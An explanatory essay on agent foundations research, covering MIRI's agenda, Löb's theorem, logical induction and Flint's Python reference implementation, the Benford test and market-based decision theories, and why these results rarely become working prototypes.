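# Why theoretical agent foundations results rarely become working prototypes, and what that shows

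## What is agent foundations, and what would count as a prototype of its results?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions, with the aim of understanding and aligning advanced AI. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and aligning a system means making it reliably pursue goals that are good for people. The field grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented its programme along with six supporting papers. In July 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that researchers would split their time about evenly between the two.

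*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) puts most of its problems under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem an intelligent system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why a practical system could be expected to solve it. The explanation would have to wait until such systems existed, but work on the statement could start at once. They did not think it was enough for a practical implementation to seem to work. For example, in 2002 a genetic algorithm used to design an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution.

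Three of the agenda's questions matter most for what follows. One concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows, such as a distant digit of pi. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone with the machine's full plans may still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of what they believe. The agenda's goal is a sound way to assign probabilities to logical sentences, and it describes one known obstacle to programming a solution. Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive starting set of probabilities in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no computer program can approximate it.

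Decision theory raises a different difficulty, usually illustrated with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Say that both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. Now suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the player, running the same program. Both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. An agent using standard causal reasoning still defects, because it treats the copy's move as fixed while varying its own. To do better, it needs an account of logical counterfactuals, which describe what would be true if a deterministic program gave an output that it does not in fact give.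 Soares and Fallenstein had no such account, and they pointed out that the example quickly becomes messy, since it is unclear how to treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

The third question is about embedded agents, which are part of the environment they reason about and can be copied, changed or destroyed by it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the question with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. It formally defines an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight,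 and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. There is no comparable theory of Emmy, though the search for one continues. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove the failures of AIXI as an embedded agent that earlier writers had mostly asserted.

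### Provability and Löb's theorem

Much of this work models reasoning as a search for proofs. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving new statements from old ones, and a proof is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer can check a proof mechanically. It can also search for one by going through all possible texts in order of length and stopping at the first that proves the target statement. If there is no proof, the search never ends. The usual system in agent foundations is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode texts, Peano Arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs, including "S is provable".

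A formal system that can reason about its own proofs is limited in what it can prove about them. Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, says roughly that mathematics can prove that two plus two is not five, but unless mathematics is inconsistent, it cannot prove that nobody will ever find a proof that two plus two is five. More generally, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

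Löb's theorem, from 1955, is a close relative. Löb showed that the system proves the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true" only for those S that it can prove anyway, even though the sentence sounds harmless for any S. Sevilla Molina, in *Löb's theorem and computer programs*, phrases the sentence as a statement about a proof-searching program, "if the search for S ever halts, then S".

The argument takes Gödel's result as given. Suppose the system proves "if S is provable, then S". With the denial of S added as a new axiom, the enlarged system can prove that the original one does not prove S. But adding the denial of S could cause a contradiction only if the original system proved S, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent. Since adding the denial of S leads to a contradiction, the original system proves S.

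Löb's theorem also lets us prove S by proving that a proof of S would make S true. This has odd results for programs that reason about themselves. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof that taking the five leads to some amount x and taking the ten leads to some smaller amount y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then, given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. This makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of P would make P true. The proof system can verify this, so P is provable by Löb's theorem.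 An agent with enough time to search therefore takes the five, and giving it more time doesn't change that.

The same theorem is an obstacle to trust between agents. An agent about to build a smarter successor would like to reason that the successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound. Claiming that its own thinking is sound amounts to asserting "if S is provable, then S" for every S, which the agent's own system cannot prove. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the theorem appears often in the institute's papers because it is the basic case of an algorithm treating its own output as part of the world.

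Löb's theorem also changes the prisoner's dilemma when the players are programs that can read each other's source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz's notion of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form such a pair, and both players get 2. This arrangement is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs about what the opponent will do, which gave what they call modal agents. Their proofs set no limit on the length of the search, but any program that is actually run needs one.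 Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length exist for that purpose.

### Starting from unlimited computing power

Ignoring how much computation a search needs was a deliberate choice. In a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI said it picks its problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to maximize a score sent by a box the computer could not tamper with, brute force would work. The computer could try every program up to some size as a hypothesis about the box, keep those that fit the observations, and take the actions they predict will score well. Making diamond is harder because the hypotheses are opaque programs, and this method has no way to find the carbon atoms inside them. Nobody could write the diamond-making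 program even with that computer, which MIRI took as a sign that concepts were missing and not just speed.

It cited chess most often as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must hide a human operator. He was right about the operator, but he argued partly that no machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow necessarily from a position the way one step of a calculation follows from another. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) showed that a machine could in principle play by examining every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then working backwards. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, and *unbounded analysis*, a reference page on MIRI's method,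 acknowledges that this took several new ideas.

Shannon's paper supports the method, though less neatly than the analogy suggests. Most of it is about playing tolerably well rather than perfectly. With about 30 legal moves in a position and 40 moves in a game, there are some 10^120 variations, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon instead stops the search after a few moves and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula (a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a pawn 1), while keeping the ideal procedure's alternation between one's own best move and the opponent's best reply. The paper therefore presents both the idealised algorithm and a bounded version of it, meaning a cut-down form with explicit limits on time, memory or proof length. Shannon also mentions a working device that handled one small part of the problem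 36 years before his paper, a 1914 machine that could force checkmate with king and rook against king.

Not every ideal solution can be cut down so well. A program can sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds the correct one. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which could take about 77,000 years to try at a million a second. Merge sort, a standard method, needs fewer than a hundred comparisons, and it is not a trimmed version of the exhaustive search. A programmer who knew only the exhaustive search would understand what sorting is but know almost nothing about how to do it efficiently.

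MIRI's post says the point of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms"; Deep Blue never computed a full game tree either. The concepts should carry over, as search trees did in chess. *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that some errors are more likely to go unnoticed when nobody can run the code. As a substitute test, it recommends trying to write the program on a whiteboard and checking whether any part can't be turned into pseudocode. A theory of chess that relies on "the ideal goodness of a move" without defining it fails this test, as does an agent whose formula includes a term for "all effects on my own hardware" with no rule for computing it.

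In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair grants that other sciences depend on experiments and prototypes, but thinks AI differs because there may be only one chance to build something safe. This argument has force against relying on trial and error with a very powerful system, but much less against testing small programs, which can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone. Altair's reason for not running such tests now is that he does not expect them to advance his work, so he would be doing them only to tick a box.

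### A scale of implementation

People tend to use the word "implementation" for several quite different kinds of program that fall between a theorem and a useful product. Finding the shortest route on a road map gives an example of each.

| Step | What the program does | Example from route finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Follows a published definition literally, to make it concrete and not to be useful | Lists every route from A to B, adds up the lengths and returns the shortest; finishes only on a tiny map |
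| Evaluator | Computes what given agents would do according to the theory, without those agents doing any reasoning | Works out how many shortest-route drivers would cross a certain bridge, with no driver planning anything |
| Test environment | Provides a world in which agents can act and get a score | A simulated town with road closures, open to any route finder |
| Bounded version tested on a task | Runs under explicit limits on a problem that its author set up, with a measured result | A search that stops after one second, timed on a map the author drew |
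| Working prototype | Performs the task on inputs its author did not prepare, well enough for a test against alternatives | A route finder that takes any city's published map and competes with rival methods |
| Component of a useful system | Does a job inside something that people use for its own sake | The routing code in a delivery firm's dispatch software |

The steps are ordered by distance from the definition, but projects need not go through them from top to bottom. A test environment can exist for years without an agent worth testing in it. The easiest mistake is to confuse an evaluator with an agent. An evaluator can output "these two programs cooperate", the same result one would see if two programs had read each other's code and decided to cooperate, even though no such programs have run. Some ideals cannot reach even the top row. AIXI is uncomputable, so any program based on it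 is already a bounded version. An asymptotic guarantee, a theorem about behavior in the limit, does not by itself carry over to any of these steps, because it need not constrain a given finite run.

The most important distinction is between a bounded version and a working prototype. It depends on who chose the inputs and whether the method was compared with others. An author who chooses the inputs can unintentionally choose ones that suit the method.

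A fair test of the theory needs results that are defined exactly enough to program and that somebody has tried to program. These include logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and related, more practical treatments of logical uncertainty; modal agents and the wider family of games between programs; and Botworld, a simulated world that MIRI built for studying embedded agents. The decision theories for Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on both the agent's choice and a prediction or copy of that choice, are less fully specified but too central to leave out. The comparison is with AIXI and other theories of ideal agents that did lead to programs.

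Nobody appears to have counted agent foundations results and checked how many led to running code, so "rarely" is a judgement based on a handful of well-known cases. These cases were chosen partly because someone had tried to implement them, so they probably make the record look better than it is. The field is also small. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for its third conference, for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026.

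## What happens when the logical induction algorithm is run?

Logical induction is a good first case because the theory came with a complete algorithm. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed logical induction as a partial solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Under ordinary probability theory, anyone sure that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi, because arithmetic settles both. But someone who hasn't computed the digit should presumably assign about a 10% probability to its being a 7.

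### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the laws of probability with a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell its share, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner publishes a new table of prices every day. A "deductive process" also releases a growing list of proved sentences, which is finite on any day. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

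A trader is a program that bets against these prices. On day n, it has a number of steps polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³) to work out how many shares of each sentence it would buy or sell at any prices the market might set. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, which is partly unknown, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate that value in every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the sentences proved so far true. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

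Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day spends 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that, each purchase immediately earns a 50-cent profit. The trader's possible loss stops growing once the proof appears, but its profit grows without limit, so this market fails the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" has been proved, but neither A nor B ever will be. If A is priced at 20 cents and B at 30, ten shares of each cost five dollars. At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars.

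The floor matters because profit alone is not enough to exploit the market. If the price of some sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could buy 10 shares at the bottom of one swing and sell them at the top, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It would make money on every completed swing, but the amount it could lose before the next sale would keep growing, so it would not exploit the market. A trader that never held more than one share would exploit it, because it would collect a small profit each time and its risk would stay limited. The prices of a logical inductor therefore can't swing forever, and each settles on a limit.

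Many of the paper's proofs take a defect in the prices and describe a trader that would profit from it. One result concerns sentences that are easy to write down and hard to prove. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though there is no general proof that it always will. For each number n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but the run may take far longer than n days. If the market went on pricing such sentences below 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the run to finish, collect the dollar and buy another. So for large enough n, the market prices the nth sentence close to a dollar by day n, however long the run takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones. A similar argument gives the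 10% for distant digits of pi, provided that those digits are hard to predict.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Prices that no trader can exploit are hard to find because the trades and the right prices depend on each other. The worst case is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A share in it pays a dollar if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and nothing otherwise, so they should sell. A trader that follows this rule will buy or sell whatever price the market sets.

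Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring traders to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price can only slightly change the number of shares they trade. A continuous trader can still buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51, but at some price in between it must trade zero shares, and the market can set that price. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with limited precision. To guarantee continuity, the algorithm requires each trader to submit a formula for its trades that combines current and past prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, maximum and a form of division that can't divide by zero.

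Each day, after the deductive process supplies its list of proved sentences, three subroutines run. One of them, Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and scales down the trades so that the trader never loses more than b dollars in any world consistent with the proved sentences. Suppose the budget is two dollars and the trader is already down one dollar in the worst world. If its next trade could lose four more dollars in that world, Budgeter divides the whole trade by four, so that it can lose only the remaining dollar. If the trader's own trades have already lost the full budget in some world, Budgeter permanently stops it from trading.

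TradingFirm combines many traders into one. It draws them from a list that contains every polynomial-time trader. The list has an entry for every pair of a Turing machine (the usual mathematical model of a program) and a polynomial. The machine runs for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and any output that isn't a valid trade counts as no trade. On day n, TradingFirm uses the first n traders on the list. It takes a version of trader number k for every whole-dollar budget b, starting at one dollar, multiplies that version's trades by 2^(−k−b), and adds up the results. There are infinitely many budgets, but the sum is still computable because above a certain size the budget doesn't affect the trades. The budgets stop a reckless trader's losses from cancelling out a clever trader's gains. A version with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and after weighting, the possible losses of all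 versions add up to at most two dollars.

MarketMaker then searches for prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed. The cube can have any number of dimensions, so a table of prices for ten sentences is a point in a ten-dimensional cube. The map used here raises each price by the number of shares TradingFirm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but keeps every price between zero and one dollar. At a fixed point, TradingFirm buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't make a profit in any world. These exact prices may not be fractions, so MarketMaker tries tables of fractions until it finds one where TradingFirm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world on day n. This limit is half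 a dollar on day 1 and a quarter on day 2, so the total gains stay below a dollar.

No trader exploits the market. If one did, TradingFirm would too, because it collects a fixed fraction of that trader's winnings and loses at most two dollars on everything else. But TradingFirm never gains as much as a dollar, so it does not exploit the market.

The same figures guarantee only weak protection at any given time. TradingFirm gains less than one dollar and loses at most two on the other traders, so the winnings of trader k with budget b stay below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of five dollars, this limit is 98,304 dollars. For trader number 1,000 with the same budget, it has more than 300 digits. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the proof gives no better limit, and a useful trader could easily come much later than number 1,000 in a list of all Turing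 machines.

### Flint's program

The algorithm passes MIRI's whiteboard test, since every part of it can be written as pseudocode. Alex Flint implemented it in Python with support from the Monastic Academy. The resulting *Logical induction in Python* follows the published definitions closely and puts "simplicity over efficiency", which makes it a reference implementation. Its main function takes one trader and one observation, which is a sentence to treat as true from then on. It returns a table of credences, which are the market's prices written as numbers from 0 to 1.

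| Part of the algorithm | In the theory | In Flint's code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Any claims in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic | Labels such as "the sky is blue", joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" |
| Proved sentences | A deductive process releases them | The user enters one per update |
| Traders | A list of every polynomial-time trader | The user enters one per update |
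| Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker | Computed each day | Computed at each update |

The biggest omission is the list of traders. Flint has the user supply them because a program that worked through all Turing machines would be impossible to test in practice. Most machines early in such a list would never produce a valid trade. The theory doesn't fix the order of the list, so users can put the interesting traders first. But a run of three updates includes only three traders, so the user's choice of traders largely determines the result.

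The program also can't derive anything about numbers, though it can work out that "A or B" is true if A is. A label such as "the sky is blue" is only for human readers, and the code would work the same way if the label were "X1". To get the program to assign a 10% probability to a particular value for a digit of pi, a user would have to enter sentences about the digits, enter the known digits one at a time as observations, and write traders that bet on how often each digit comes up.

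A small example that comes with the code has one trader and one sentence, "Socrates is a man". At price p, the trader buys min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10p)) shares, where a negative number means it sells. It buys one share at any price up to 0.7 and sells one at any price from 0.9 up. Between those prices, the number of shares it buys falls linearly from 1 to −1.

| Price | Shares bought | Gain if the sentence is true | Gain if it is false |
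|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −0.5 | −0.075 | 0.425 |
| 0.90 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The search looks for a price at which neither of the two gains is above the tolerance, here set to 0.01. Any price from about 0.795 to 0.801 would do, and the program returns 4/5, the simplest fraction in that range. This is correct, since the trader stays out of the market at that price. But the 80% comes from the threshold that Flint wrote into the trader, not from any evidence about Socrates. A threshold of 0.3 would have produced a credence of 0.3.

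In a second example, Flint runs three updates, entering as observations "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal", then "Socrates is mortal", then "Socrates is a man". With each one, he adds another trader that follows the same rule, based on a threshold of 0.5 for the "if" sentence.

| Update | Sentence entered as true | Credence in "Socrates is a man" | Credence in the "if" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
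| 1 | The "if" sentence | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "Socrates is mortal" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Socrates is a man" | 0 | 1 |

At the end, the program gives a credence of 0 to a sentence it has just received as true. It also gives 0 to the "if" sentence immediately after observing it, and it never lists "Socrates is mortal" because no trader uses that sentence.

None of this breaks the rules of the algorithm. MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's gains in every world, including worlds that the observations have ruled out, so observations affect the prices only through Budgeter. Suppose a trader keeps buying shares in a sentence that will later be proved. Until the proof arrives, there are worlds where the shares are worthless, so every purchase uses up budget, and the versions of the trader with small budgets stop trading one after another. When the proof arrives, those worlds are ruled out, and the remaining versions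 can keep buying without risk while the price is below a dollar. MarketMaker's tolerance keeps shrinking, so before long it can keep their gains small enough only by moving the price towards a dollar.

A sentence's price therefore rises only if some trader buys the sentence. In Flint's example, no trader took account of the price of "Socrates is a man". Adding a trader that bought it at the third update might not have raised the price immediately. In the paper's weighting, all the versions of a third trader together have a weight of one eighth. If they buy one share at a price of zero, they stand to gain an eighth of a dollar, which is exactly the tolerance on day 3. The price would have to move the next day, when the tolerance halves.

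In the package's own demonstration, "the sky is blue" has a credence of 1 after the first update, and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a credence of 0. After the second update, the two credences are swapped. The credences after the first update break the rules of probability, because the second sentence is true whenever the first is and so must be at least as probable. A logical inductor has to respect this rule in the limit, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require it on any particular day.

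### What the search costs

Flint identifies three factors that each grow exponentially with the number of sentences. With ten sentences, even if the program tried only prices in multiples of ten cents, each sentence would have 11 possible prices, giving 11^10, or about 26 billion, price tables. For each table, the program has to calculate TradingFirm's gain in 2^10 = 1,024 worlds, one for each way the ten sentences can be true or false. The formula for the trades also gets longer, because Budgeter has to calculate the worst possible loss over all worlds, and the formula it produces can contain more than a thousand copies of the trader's original one.

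At a million checks per second, checking 26 billion tables in 1,024 worlds each would take about 307 days, even if the longer formula took no extra time. With prices in one-cent steps, there are about 10^20 tables, and the search would take 3.6 billion years. These figures are for a complete search. The program stops at the first table that passes, so a lucky run can be much shorter.

The three factors multiply together. With prices in steps of ten cents, each additional sentence multiplies the work by up to 11 × 2 × 2 = 44. This growth is far slower than a tower of exponents such as 2^(2^(2^10)), but it still rules out anything beyond a handful of sentences. The work also grows with time. If halving the tolerance each day means halving the steps between prices, then with ten sentences the number of tables grows about a thousandfold every day. New traders also join every day and can bring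 new sentences.

A better-written program could avoid much of this work. Numerical methods for finding fixed points don't have to try every fraction in turn, and a logic solver could skip many of the worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that the limit on the traders' running time is a choice. Allowing traders only about n² steps on day n, for example, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. They don't give a running time for their own algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They wrote the definitions for clarity and left the trade-off between speed and quality as an open problem.

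Flint's program shows that the definitions fit together and that a computer can carry out the daily step on tiny examples. It doesn't show how well logical induction would work with a serious list of traders, because running it with one would take too much computation. Two further limits apply to every logical inductor, however fast the computer.

### No way to know how long to wait

Even with an unlimited computing budget, someone using a logical inductor to judge a conjecture could not generally calculate how many days to run it before its price is reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any sentence and margin of error and return a number of days after which the sentence's price, if the sentence has a proof, stays within that margin of a dollar.

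The proof assumes that a program can compute f and derives a contradiction. For any given sentence, two searches run in parallel. One looks for a proof of the sentence. The other looks for a margin and a day past f's deadline when the price is still at least that margin below a dollar. If the sentence has a proof, the proof search eventually finds it, and the price search never succeeds because f is correct. If the sentence has no proof, the proof search never ends, but the price search eventually succeeds because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence always settles below a dollar. Whichever search stops therefore shows whether the sentence has a proof. No program can decide that for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can compute f.

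This is less damaging than it sounds. The argument uses only three facts: a program computes the prices, they approach a dollar for every provable sentence, and they approach a limit below a dollar for every other sentence. All three are also true of a very crude method that prices every sentence at zero, searches for proofs, and raises a sentence's price to a dollar when it finds one. Nobody can compute in advance how long that takes either, yet people still find proof-searching programs useful. Unlike the crude method, logical induction also recognises patterns before the proofs are found, as with the slow program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2.

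In practice, it would therefore be more useful to know when the pattern recognition starts. The theorem about such sentences holds from some day onwards, which could be the tenth or the 10^100th. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor, and the bound of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars on a trader's winnings helps explain why. The market has to correct its prices for a pattern only when ignoring it would lose too much money to a trader, and if that trader is far down the list, the market can set an enormous number of bad prices first.

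### No finite test of the criterion

The other limit concerns testing. If any logical inductor's price tables for its first million days are replaced with arbitrary ones, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations. To see why it holds, suppose a trader could exploit the altered market. We could then build a new trader for the original market that does nothing for a million days and afterwards makes the same trades. Whenever the formula for a trade uses a price from the first million days, the new trader substitutes a stored copy of the altered price. The two traders' winnings differ only by what the first one won or lost in that early period, which is a limited amount. The new trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible.

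A program could print zero for every sentence for a million days, then switch to the real algorithm's prices, and still meet the criterion. Another could give sensible prices for a million days and violate the criterion afterwards, so no finite output can show whether a program is a logical inductor. The criterion also depends on more than the limits that the prices eventually approach. Using those limits as the prices on every day would not give a logical inductor, because a market's prices must be computable, and the limits would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

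Every asymptotic guarantee has some of this weakness. Merge sort takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n on a list of n items, and no set of timings could prove that this holds for all n. But anyone can check whether a sorted list is in order, and a single mistake shows that the program is faulty. The constants in merge sort's running time are also small, so the guarantee is informative for lists of ordinary length. Logical induction, by contrast, has no standard by which a price table on day 3 could be wrong, and the only known constants are astronomical.

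Programmers can still test the parts of this algorithm. On any given day, they can check that MarketMaker's prices keep TradingFirm's gain within the tolerance and that Budgeter keeps a trader's losses within its budget. Both checks are finite, and a failure would reveal a bug. A credence of 0 for a sentence just entered as true looks like a bug but isn't one, so programmers can't use it as a test. Comparing logical induction with another method would require a standard from outside the theory, such as the accuracy of each method's probabilities on a fixed set of questions after a fixed amount of computing. The criterion can't be used to predict how a logical inductor would score.

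### What its authors claimed

In their introduction, Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" for three reasons. It wastes computing resources, its guarantees hold only asymptotically or in the limit, and it has no method for choosing what to reason about.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Its algorithm is designed to have just two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper proves that ten others follow. These include calibration, so that claims priced at 30% turn out true about 30% of the time, and a form of trust in the reasoner's own future beliefs. It was surprising, and worth publishing, that so much follows from one condition about betting. The proofs hold whether or not anyone can run the program.

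One of the remaining properties was impossible to achieve. The philosopher Haim Gaifman had proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general law, and eventually all of them, should become certain of it. No computable method can do this and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit. By contrast, "Logical Induction" does not attempt to achieve efficiency.

"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's ideal method from 1964 for predicting the next item in a sequence. Solomonoff's method considers programs that could have produced the data so far and, like AIXI, gives more weight to simpler ones. TradingFirm similarly gives more weight to traders that come earlier in the list. Solomonoff's method predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a fixed amount of error, but no program can carry it out exactly. Logical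 induction does have an algorithm, and in the limit it does as well as Solomonoff's method by the same kind of measure. Solomonoff's theory also became a starting point for approximations that do run, much as Shannon's ideal procedure did in chess.

The third reason given is harder to fix with a faster approximation, because the algorithm has no way to choose which question to work on. A mathematician can spend a week on one conjecture and ignore everything else, but a logical inductor assigns probabilities to the sentences its traders mention, in an order that depends on a list of programs drawn up before anyone asked the question. Flint's users can get around this by writing traders that bet on the sentence they care about, but then a human has chosen what the program works on and written the ideas it will use.

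This matters a great deal for an agent that has to act. It might need to know within a minute whether a piece of code is safe, and only well enough to decide whether to run it. In 1967, Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the properties their algorithm lacks.

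## Which parts of reasoning under logical uncertainty have been made practical?

Logical induction requires so much computation largely because of its scope. It has to set prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, on any sentence a trader might mention. Several projects each cover only one kind of sentence, decision or program. Only some of them build on logical induction, and the earliest predates it.

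### One family of sentences

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum test for any method that quickly assigns probabilities to sentences. The test uses a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3, which begins with 3^3, or 27, and 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. By Benford's law, a fraction log10(2), or about 30.1%, of the numbers in many natural sequences start with a 1, and ordinary powers of 3 provably follow the law. Without a shortcut to the digit, log10(2) is therefore the sensible probability to give the claim that it is a 1. A method passes the Benford test if its probabilities for such claims approach this figure as the sequence goes on.

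A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.30103, so the algorithm has to reach the figure by a general method. The 2015 algorithm compares candidate probabilities by looking for groups of similar sentences. One small program picks out a group that contains the sentence in question, such as claims that a power of 3 starts with a 1. Another small program tests the candidate by narrowing the group, say to odd powers. The algorithm then calculates what fraction of the sentences already settled by a proof search in the narrowed group are true. A candidate of 30% does badly if that fraction is too far from 30% for a sample of that size, or if only a long program can describe the group. For each test, the algorithm uses the group that suits the candidate best. It returns the candidate whose worst test result is best.

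The paper proves that this algorithm passes a more general version of the test, which covers any easily recognised sequence of sentences whose truth values fast programs can't distinguish from flips of a biased coin. The paper assumes that the giant powers of 3 form such a sequence. It reports no run of the algorithm, and a run wouldn't get far. For sentence number N in a list of all sentences, the algorithm considers only programs shorter than log N bits, which at N = 1,000 means fewer than 10 bits. It doesn't consider a program of 100 bits, about as long as a 12-letter word, until around sentence number 10^30, and by then it may need some 10^120 simulations.

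This work is a forerunner of logical induction, not a simplification of it, since Garrabrant and colleagues cited it in their logical induction paper a year later. It shows that restricting the set of sentences is not enough to make a method practical if the method still searches over all programs.

### Bidding on decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) keeps the idea of a market but uses it to make decisions. The agent faces a long series of choices and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each option it takes. Hypotheses replace the traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. For example, the agent might choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi.

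In each round, the hypotheses bid for control of the agent's choice, and each bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winning hypothesis receives the resulting reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digit of pi will outbid one that promises 0.6 from the sure payment, but it pays 0.9 and gets back 0.5 on average. If it starts with a wealth of 2, then after about four rounds it can't afford to outbid its rival. The rival pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back, so it can keep bidding indefinitely. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so the agent never stops testing those that promise more than the agent expects.

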